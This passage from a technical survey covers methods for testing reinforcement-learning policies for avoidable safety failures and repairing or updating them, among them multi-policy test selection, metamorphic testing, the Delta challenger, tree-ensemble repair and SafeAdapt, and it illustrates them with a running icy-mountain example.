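Failures prove much less, because every tested policy can fail from a state that has a safe policy. Suppose each of 15 trained policies has an 80 percent chance of failing from such a state. If the failures are independent, all 15 fail about 3.5 percent of the time. Policies trained in the same way tend to share weaknesses, which makes a unanimous failure more likely.

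### Tests that most policies fail and at least one passes

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* uses a group of policies to choose tests that will also be useful for other policies. Suppose *m* policies run a test *x* and *f* of them fail. The difficulty of the test is then

difficulty(*x*) = *f* / *m* if *f* < *m*, and 0 if *f* = *m*.

A test that every policy fails scores 0 because it may be unsolvable. With 15 policies, the highest possible score is 14/15, for a test that only one policy passes.

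Choosing tests only by difficulty could produce many copies of the same test. The method therefore sorts the tests into a grid by how much the policies' observations vary during the test and how uncertain the policies are about which action to take. It keeps only the most difficult test in each cell.

The experiments used simplified versions of four Atari games, with more than 100 policies trained for each game. Tests were selected using 15 strong policies and then run on 20 others of similar strength. A policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps. The table shows the results for tests from MDPFuzz, a program that searches for failures of a single policy by randomly changing starting states.

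| Game | One policy's failures that another policy could pass | New policies' failure rate on one policy's failures | New policies' failure rate on tests selected by 15 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% | about 41% |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% | about 94% |

In Breakout, most of the mistakes that MDPFuzz found were specific to the policy it had tested, since other policies failed only a quarter of the tests. In Space Invaders, 62 percent of the tests were not passed by any policy in the group. The study suggests that many of these tests may be unsolvable, but comparing policies cannot show whether they are.

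Adding policies to the group has diminishing returns. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of policies, *m*, while one more policy raises the highest possible score by only 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)). The increase is 1/6 when going from two policies to three, but 1/240 when going from 15 to 16.

Each test fixes the random draws, which excludes states like Bridge. A walker there has only one action, so with the same draws either every policy gets across or none does, and the difficulty is 0 either way. But luck can still matter when policies behave differently. Suppose a hazard kills 90 percent of agents whatever they do, and 15 policies reach it at different steps, so that each faces a different draw. At least one policy survives in 79 percent of such tests, and the rule then counts the test as solvable. Because the rule favours tests that only one policy passes, it also favours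 tests that a policy passed by luck. The simplified version of Breakout avoids this problem because nothing in it is random.

The grid reduces dependence on a single unusual policy. When the study took the 2,500 most difficult tests in Asterix, one of the 20 new policies accounted for 91 percent of all passes. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

### Passing a harder version and failing an easier one

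A tester with only one policy can compare its behavior on related inputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know a program's correct output but know how its outputs for two inputs should relate. For example, a route planner's shortest route should not get longer when a new road opens.

Eniser and colleagues apply this to policies. Let *s* be a state and *t* an easier version of it, for example the same motorway with one car removed. Write *r* for the tested policy's risk and *m* for the minimum risk. If the policy does worse in the easier state, then

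*r*(*t*) > *r*(*s*) ≥ *m*(*s*) ≥ *m*(*t*).

So the policy's risk at *t* is higher than it needs to be, by at least *r*(*t*) − *r*(*s*).

In the mountain example, suppose the tester knows only that Fork is no harder than Bridge. A policy that goes right at Fork always crashes from Fork but crashes from Bridge only 90 percent of the time, so its excess risk at Fork is at least 0.1. This proves that the policy has a fault, but the bound is far below the true excess risk of 1.

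Estimating risks takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues also use a faster test that runs the policy once from a harder state and once from an easier one, with the same random draws. If only the run from the easier state fails, they call the failure a seed-bug. A seed-bug doesn't always mean that the policy chose badly. If one icy path is fatal 10 percent of the time and another 20 percent, some draws will kill a walker on the safer path but not on the other. In Lunar Lander, though, 98 percent of the seed-bugs were also bugs when judged by estimated risk.

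One of the three test environments was a simulated two-lane motorway, small enough that the exact answers could be computed. The comparison of risks found 553 bugs on average, against 589 for the exact method. For seed-bugs, the figures were 71 and 80.

Comparing estimated risks can produce false bug reports. Eniser and colleagues estimate each risk from 50 runs, compare a state with up to 500 harder versions, and leave confidence bounds to future work. Suppose a perfect policy has an unavoidable risk of 10 percent in every version. If it fails 5 of 50 runs from the state under test, it has a 43 percent chance of failing fewer than 5 from any given harder version, which would be wrongly reported as a bug. After five comparisons, the chance of at least one false report is 94 percent. A tester should repeat the runs for any pair that seems to reveal a bug.

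The change should also be small, because the policy will probably fail a much harder version as well, and the tester then learns nothing. Eniser and colleagues therefore change only one thing at a time, such as a single car or the height of the ground. The method misses an avoidable failure if the policy also fails all the harder versions. A policy that is bad everywhere may therefore show fewer of these bugs than one that is usually good.

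### What "easier" has to guarantee

The argument depends on *m*(*t*) ≤ *m*(*s*), and it isn't enough for *t* to look easier to a person. The requirement for seed-bugs is stricter. For every policy starting from *s*, some policy starting from *t* must succeed on every set of random draws on which the first policy succeeds.

On the simulated motorway, this is plausible because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. A driver can make the same decisions whether or not the extra car is there. In real traffic, removing one car might let the car behind it speed up and cause an accident.

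In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) present a testing tool for any simulator with the usual step and reset functions. They used it to apply the method to Cart Pole, treating a start as easier when the pole's angle was smaller. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy kept the pole up from the larger angle but dropped it from the smaller one.

A state with a smaller pole angle is not always easier, although Gross and colleagues assume it is. A pole that leans left while swinging right is returning to vertical. If the tester sets it upright without changing its speed, it starts to fall to the right. The relation would need to account for the speed of the pole and the position and speed of the cart.

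The failures may still have been avoidable. Eniser and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, the relation only has to guarantee that *t* is solvable whenever *s* is. Cart Pole is deterministic after the start. If a good policy can balance the pole from every start in the tested range, all 100 failures were avoidable. But then every other failure in that range was avoidable too, and the tester did not need the comparison.

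Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) remove the guesswork for planning problems without chance in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*. From the written model, they compute a number *D*(*s*, *t*) such that the best cost of reaching the goal from *t* is guaranteed to be at least *D*(*s*, *t*) lower than the best cost from *s*. Suppose *D*(*s*, *t*) is 3, and the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 10 from *s* and 8 from *t*. The best plan from *s* costs at most 10, so the best plan from *t* costs at most 10 − 3 = 7, and the policy's cost from *t* is at least 1 higher than necessary.

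*D* can also be negative, so *t* no longer has to be the easier state. If the optimal cost from *t* is at most 2 units higher than from *s*, and the policy's cost is 10 from *s* and 13 from *t*, the policy has again wasted at least one unit from *t*. In the experiments, this method found bugs much faster than searching for better plans, and combining the two worked best in almost all cases. However, the method requires a full model, which a tester with only a simulator doesn't have.

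### A challenger trained on the agent's own test runs

He and colleagues train a new agent, the challenger, to compare with the tested one instead of altering the task. Their tool, Delta, first spends two hours looking for safety failures and records every run. It then trains the challenger on these recordings alone, which takes much less time than training the original agent. Both agents then start from the same states for another two hours, and Delta reports an "optimality bug" if the challenger earns more reward.

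Delta assumes that the tested policy and the environment are deterministic, so a single pair of runs is enough to prove that a better result was possible.

In five simulated control tasks, Delta found an average of about 2,518 such bugs per task, from 106 in Cart Pole to 5,450 in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Delta found 50.2 percent more bugs than the best of three other testing programs that used the same challenger to judge their results.

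These numbers are hard to interpret as counts of faults. The 3,752 bugs in Mountain Car fell into only 58 small regions of starting states, and the agent's runs from them followed three or four patterns of behaviour. In Acrobot, the challenger was slightly worse than the tested agent on average, yet it won thousands of times. Two equally good agents that behave a little differently will each win from some starting states, and He and colleagues count a challenger's win by any margin as a bug.

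Most of these wins also have nothing to do with safety. In Mountain Car, the challenger wins if it reaches the hilltop one step sooner. In Cart Pole, however, every successful run earns the maximum reward, so the tested agent can lose only if it failed. To find avoidable safety failures in the other tasks, a tester would have to count only the starts from which the tested agent failed and the challenger did not.

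He and colleagues suggest that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the agent is close to optimal. This is weak evidence, because the challenger can learn only from what the agent did. If a walker always goes right at Fork, the recordings contain no example of going left. The training method that worked best in the study keeps the challenger close to the recorded actions, so it would probably go right too. He and colleagues acknowledge that Delta can miss bugs in regions that the safety tests explored poorly, and describe its count as a lower bound.

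In environments with randomness, they run each agent five times from every start and report a bug if a statistical test gives a *p*-value below 0.05. On a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with random gusts of wind, this found 88 bugs, compared with 32 for the best alternative. But a search tests many starts, and with five runs per agent, the test wrongly reports a bug for about 48 of every 1,000 starts where the agents are equally good. Some of the 88 bugs may therefore be due to chance.

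### Starting where the task is hardest

Lin and colleagues' method, Priority Random Testing, chooses where to look for failures. The tester specifies in advance where they expect the task to be hardest, and the method tries those starting states first and spreads the rest evenly. It does not use the locations of earlier failures.

The method places each new test far from the existing ones. Suppose the starts are numbers from 0 to 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, while 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The method therefore tends to test the edges early, which suits tasks like Cart Pole, where extreme starts are the hardest. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest starts to be in the middle, so they rearranged the range to make the method begin there.

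Lin and colleagues measured the average number of tests needed to find a first failure in their well-trained agents. In Cart Pole, their method needed 63 tests and random testing needed 492. In Lunar Lander, the figures were 70 and 533. For the walking humanoid, they were 525 and 1,261, but their method's advantage over two of the other methods was not statistically significant.

In Mountain Car, the method needed 444 tests, while MDPFuzz, which is guided by reward, needed 96. The failures lay to one side of the predicted spot, and MDPFuzz found them by following the low rewards around them. In Cart Pole, where the reward gives no such guidance, MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests. The even spread guards against wrong predictions. Lin and colleagues argue against testing only the hardest starts, citing Eniser and colleagues' finding that an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

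Priority Random Testing does not check that a failed test was solvable. Lin and colleagues checked this separately by confirming that the hardest starts can be solved, and they published agents that solve them for three of the four tasks. This result extends to the other starts only if, as in metamorphic testing, the starts assumed to be easier are in fact no harder. Running the published agent from each failing start is safer, because if the agent succeeds, that start was solvable.

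How many failures are avoidable also depends on how the tester generates starting states. Lin and colleagues varied only the initial push at the top of the screen and concluded that all their Lunar Lander failures were avoidable. Eniser and colleagues also started in mid-flight, after random actions that could already have made failure certain, and found that at least half of their failures were unavoidable.

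### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the tester needs | What a reported failure proves | Avoidable failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by several policies | Several good policies that behave differently | Another policy passed with the same random draws | Those shared by the whole group, or peculiar to the tested policy |
| Metamorphic test | A valid "easier" relation and a simulator whose states can be altered | The policy's risk was higher than necessary, if the risk estimates are accurate | Those where the policy also fails every harder version tried |
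| Delta | Recorded test runs, a reward and a deterministic environment | More reward was possible, though not necessarily more safety | Those that the challenger repeats |
| Priority Random Testing | Knowledge of where the task is hardest | Only that the agent failed, unless another agent solves the same start | Those in small regions between the tests |

The methods can work together. Priority Random Testing can supply the starts, and the other three can judge the failures.

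All four identify starting states, not the decision that caused the failure. If another policy succeeds from the same start, a tester with a deterministic simulator can narrow down the decision by letting that policy take over at later and later points of the failed run. The faulty decision must come at or after the last point from which the other policy still reaches the goal. It may come well after, because a better policy might have reached the goal from a later state.

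None of the methods can prove that a failure was unavoidable. Such a proof requires an exhaustive search, like those used for planning problems, which is rarely possible in a large simulator. If no comparison shows whether certain failures were avoidable, a tester should therefore report them as a separate group instead of blaming the policy or discarding them. In the Space Invaders tests, that group would contain 62 percent of one policy's failures.

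## Repairing and updating policies with boundary states and faults

When another policy succeeds where the tested one failed, its run shows what the tested policy should have done. A developer can use such runs, or a list of faults, to repair the policy instead of training a new one. The repair has to change decisions made before the failure. *VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting policies that fail verification, traces each violation back to earlier states, because recovery is impossible once the violation has happened. Repairs of this kind assume that changing decisions near the boundary will not cause failures elsewhere.

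### A correct repair can make a policy worse

Suppose the walker on the icy mountain takes the bridge at Start, and would go slowly at Path and right at Fork. The walker crashes in 90 percent of runs, and taking the bridge is the only fault in any of them. Going right at Fork is also a fault, but the walker never reaches Fork. If a developer corrects only the fault at Start, the walker takes the road, reaches Fork, goes right and always crashes. Replacing a fault with a safe decision has raised the risk from 0.9 to 1.

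The developer could have sent the walker to the hut instead. That removes all risk, but the walker never reaches the goal.

Learned policies are also difficult to repair because they do not store each decision separately. Training a neural network to act differently in one state usually changes how it scores actions in many other states.

### Retraining on safe demonstrations

In 2024, Tappler and colleagues repaired Super Mario agents using the varied successful runs from their fuzzing. For each boundary state where the agent failed a test, they kept the parts of these runs in which Mario's horizontal position was close to his position in that state. These parts cover both the approach to the danger and the escape from it.

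They then retrained the agent on a mixture of these demonstrations and its own earlier behaviour. They raised the share of demonstrations gradually from zero to half to avoid an abrupt change in the training data. An extra term in the training objective pushed the score of each demonstrated action above the scores of the alternatives. The agent then trained for 5,000 more runs, still learning from the demonstrations as well as its new experience. Afterwards they tested it again and, if necessary, repaired it again, using both the old and new trouble spots.

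For comparison, they gave the same initial agent 15,000 more runs of ordinary training. They repeated each experiment five times. The extra training did not make the agent safer on Level 3 and could make it less safe on Level 4.

On Level 3, the first repair brought the test failure rate close to zero, but the agents still earned little reward because they failed at a point that no test covered. They may have had this weakness before the repair but seldom survived long enough to reach that point, as with the walker's mistake at Fork. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations from around that point and allowed larger changes to the network. This second repair raised the reward and kept the failure rate low.

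On Level 4, the first repair made the agent less safe overall. The agent now passed most of the tests it had originally failed, but it failed others, so the shared assumption was false after one round. The second repair fixed most of these problems, though the agent still failed one test in three of the five repetitions.

Tappler and colleagues report that repair cut the share of failed tests in a gridworld with lava from 0.16 to 0.0062. The scale of their bar chart ends at 0.03, so 0.16 may be a misprint for 0.016. After repair, the agent also reached the goal in fewer steps.

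The Mario failure rates were measured at the same boundary states that determined what to repair. They show whether the agent learned to handle those states, but a developer would need new tests to check whether the repair made the agent worse elsewhere. In random environments, a run may also succeed by luck. If a walker happened to survive the bridge, for example, that run would be treated as a safe demonstration of crossing it.

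Other work has found similar side effects. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), a simulated car slid out of its lane on a slippery patch, and two repair methods each produced a safe policy. When the researchers removed the patch, only the policy that had learned to imitate the original wherever possible stayed in its lane. *AeroRSI* (2026) reports that when a drone policy is trained only on repairs, its behavior tends to drift in states that need no repair. For example, if the repairs contain many turns, the drone starts turning too often. The remedy is to train the policy on its own current actions in those states too, and to replay the previous round's repairs.

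### Changing as little as possible

Cascioli and colleagues repair a different kind of policy, a tree ensemble, in which it is easier to see what a change affects. Each decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the truck's position is below 10, to reach a leaf that holds a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores across all its trees, initially 20, and takes the action with the highest total.

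To correct a fault, one has to change only the leaves that the state reaches, one per tree. Write *q*(*s*, *a*) for the total score of action *a* in state *s* after the repair. The method chooses new leaf values so that the sum of all absolute changes is as small as possible, subject to

*q*(*s*, *a*) < max over *b* ≠ *a* of *q*(*s*, *b*) for every fault (*s*, *a*).

Suppose a policy gives accelerating a score of 5 and braking a score of 4 when a truck is near the end of the line. Raising the braking score in one leaf by slightly more than 1 corrects the fault. Every other state that reaches this leaf also gets the higher braking score. The change may correct similar faults that nobody has found, or it may make a slow truck stop before it reaches its packages.

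Sometimes no leaf values work, because the trees cannot distinguish two states that need different actions. The method then adds a small tree that separates them, with all its scores initially set to zero.

The condition requires only a different action, not a safe one, so the replacement may also be a fault. Cascioli and colleagues therefore repeatedly find and correct faults, keeping every earlier correction in force. When they find no new faults, they try to verify the policy, and return any unsafe run they discover to the fault analysis. They prove that this loop ends with a safe policy if the model is finite, every start state has a safe policy, and time and memory are unlimited. A repair may create or expose new faults, but the number of possible faults is finite, and none can return once removed.

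Cascioli and colleagues compared changing the leaves with adding "penalty trees", which forbid one action in one exact state and leave every other decision unchanged. Both methods corrected the same faults. In the table, a start counts as unsafe if the policy can reach an unsafe state from it. They checked this exhaustively where they could and otherwise with 100 runs. All figures are percentages.

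| Problem | Unsafe starts: original | Leaf changes | Penalty trees | Runs reaching goal: original | Leaf changes | Penalty trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting aircraft parts (5 transport racks) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 69.4 | 100 | 88.3 |
| Truck on a long one-way line | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
| Truck on an icy two-way line | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Stacking blocks, version CI | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 92.8 |
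| Stacking blocks, version CA | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 92.7 |

The first two rows show the benefit of spreading a correction to similar states. For the truck problems, the evaluation used none of the starts used for repair, so these gains were not limited to cases the developers had already seen.

In version CI of the block-stacking problems, the loop found a single fault. Forbidding that one decision removed every unsafe start, and the policy still reached the goal 92.8 percent of the time. Correcting the fault through the leaves gave the same safety but lowered the goal rate to 77.7 percent, so the loss must come from the effect on other states. Cascioli and colleagues found that the repaired policies kept cycling through the same states. In version CA, choosing between the two corrections was harder because forbidding only the faulty decisions left most of the unsafe starts.

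Cascioli and colleagues report that repair does not reduce goal-reaching except in block-stacking, but their table shows a second exception, the icy two-way line. Without verification, the repair loop raised the goal rate there to 20.4 percent but left 29.3 percent of starts unsafe. Verification then exposed further faults, and correcting them removed the remaining unsafe starts but reduced the policy's successes by about a third.

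Across all 47 problems, verification proved nine repaired policies safe, so those nine have no safety failures, new or old, anywhere in the model. For the others, the results give the overall change in unsafe starts but not the number of starts that were safe before the repair and unsafe after it.

Verifying the whole policy after every small change takes a lot of computation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reduces this work by resuming verification at the earliest time step that a change could affect. All later steps need checking again because the repaired controller may reach different states.

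### Keeping old decisions safe while learning a new task

A safe policy can also become unsafe through an update unrelated to any failure. SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, starts from a policy that is safe on one task and limits how much training on a second task can change it.

Anisimov and colleagues call an action unsafe if it can lead to an unsafe state in one step, and call a state safety-critical if it has at least one such action. Boundary states are one step from a bad state. On the mountain, the boundary states are Path, Fork and Bridge, while the only safety-critical state is Slide, where it is already too late to avoid an unsafe state.

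SafeAdapt in its current form cannot be applied to the mountain, because it requires every safety-critical state to have a safe action. When this condition holds, the agent can always avoid the next unsafe state, so only the unsafe states are bad, and the safety-critical states are exactly the boundary states. On the mountain, one could instead forbid every action that can lead to a state with no safe policy, and the states to protect would then be Start, Path and Fork. Anisimov and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which a shield supplies the list of forbidden actions.

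The method gives every weight in the network an interval around its current value. Together these intervals form a box, and the method makes the box as large as it can while proving that every network inside it ranks a safe action highest in every safety-critical state.

The proof uses the probabilities that the network assigns to the actions. Suppose a state has *M* safe actions, and their combined probability is more than *M*/(1 + *M*). For three safe actions, this threshold is 75 percent. At least one safe action must then have a probability above 1/(1 + *M*), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the combined probability of the safe actions for all the networks in the box at once.

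Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after each update the method moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. The agent therefore never takes an unsafe action on the old task, as long as the list of unsafe actions is correct, there are finitely many states and the agent always takes its most probable action. Anisimov and colleagues do not prove that the agent will be safe on the new task, or that the box of allowed weights contains a policy that performs well on either task.

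In a 4-by-4 version of Frozen Lake, the holes moved between the two tasks. After unrestricted training on the new layout, the agent still chose safe actions in 88 percent of the old safety-critical states, but only 10 percent of its runs on the old layout were safe. A common alternative that penalises changes to important weights, but doesn't forbid them, kept 60 percent of runs on the old layout safe. SafeAdapt kept all of them safe. With all three methods, the agent reached the new goal every time.

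These results show how easily ordinary retraining can destroy safe behaviour that it is not meant to change. SafeAdapt prevented this, but some performance was still lost. On an 8-by-8 lake, it reached the new goal in 88 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the other methods. In a game about collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones, its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted training.

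SafeAdapt cannot repair an unsafe policy, because it finds no box around such a policy. But a developer could use it after a repair to stop later training from undoing the corrections.

### Training between two estimated borders

Both the tree repairs and SafeAdapt require knowing which decisions are unsafe. When only recorded runs of the policy are available, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates where the policy is safe and concentrates further training where the estimate is uncertain.

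A neural network first compresses each screen image into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space, the method fits two borders to the same set of runs. The inner border encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the outer border a generous one. States between them are "tentatively unsafe".

If the simulator is flexible enough, one can generate new states in the band and start the agent there. If not, the method finds recorded runs that passed through similar states and trains the agent from the starts of those runs.

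This safe region depends on the current policy, so its border can lie far from the boundary states. If the walker always goes right at Fork, Fork is outside the region even though a safe choice exists there. The band can also include states like Bridge, where more training cannot help. Prashant and Easwaran do not distinguish these states from ones like Fork.

The statistical guarantee rests on a formula for the smallest violation probability ε that the data can support. If *k* of *N* runs break the safety rule and the border has *d* adjustable parameters, then

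ε ≥ (1/*N*) · [ *k* + *d* − 1 + √(2(*k* + *d* − 1) · ln(1/δ)) ],

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. For example, with 100 violations in 1,000 runs, 11 parameters and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 0.149. The method makes such an estimate for each border and reports the two as a range.

The guarantee concerns runs on average, not individual states, and assumes that the agent will face the same distribution of runs in use as in the sample. It also applies to one fixed policy, so the developer has to collect new runs and recalculate the range after any further training.

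For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, training in the band narrowed the range of the estimated violation rate from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18, and the average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Cart Pole, the range narrowed from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15, and the reward rose from 0.80 to 0.96. The same amount of ordinary training gave ranges of 0.20–0.45 for Ant and 0.21–0.43 for Cart Pole. Targeted training therefore lowered the estimated violation rate, but the estimates still allow for violations in up to 18 percent of Ant runs and 15 percent of Cart Pole runs. Prashant and Easwaran do not count how many previously safe starts became unsafe.

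### Counting what a repair breaks

A lower failure rate can hide new failures. Suppose a policy fails from 100 of 1,000 starts, and a repair fixes 80 of them but breaks 20 that used to pass. The failure rate falls from 10 to 4 percent, but half of the 40 failures are new.

*RIPPLE* (2026) presents a training method for AI agents that write code. After training, the agent solved 8.8 percent of all tasks that it had previously failed, and failed 2.3 percent that it had previously solved, a net gain of 6.5 percentage points. Some of these changes may be luck, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In a simulator, using the same random draws before and after training makes the comparison more reliable.

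A developer who finds a new failure can then look for the faulty decision and check what the old policy would have done in the same state. If the old policy would have chosen differently, the repair introduced the fault. If it would have made the same mistake, as at Fork, the repair only let the agent reach that state, and the developer should keep the repair and correct this fault too.
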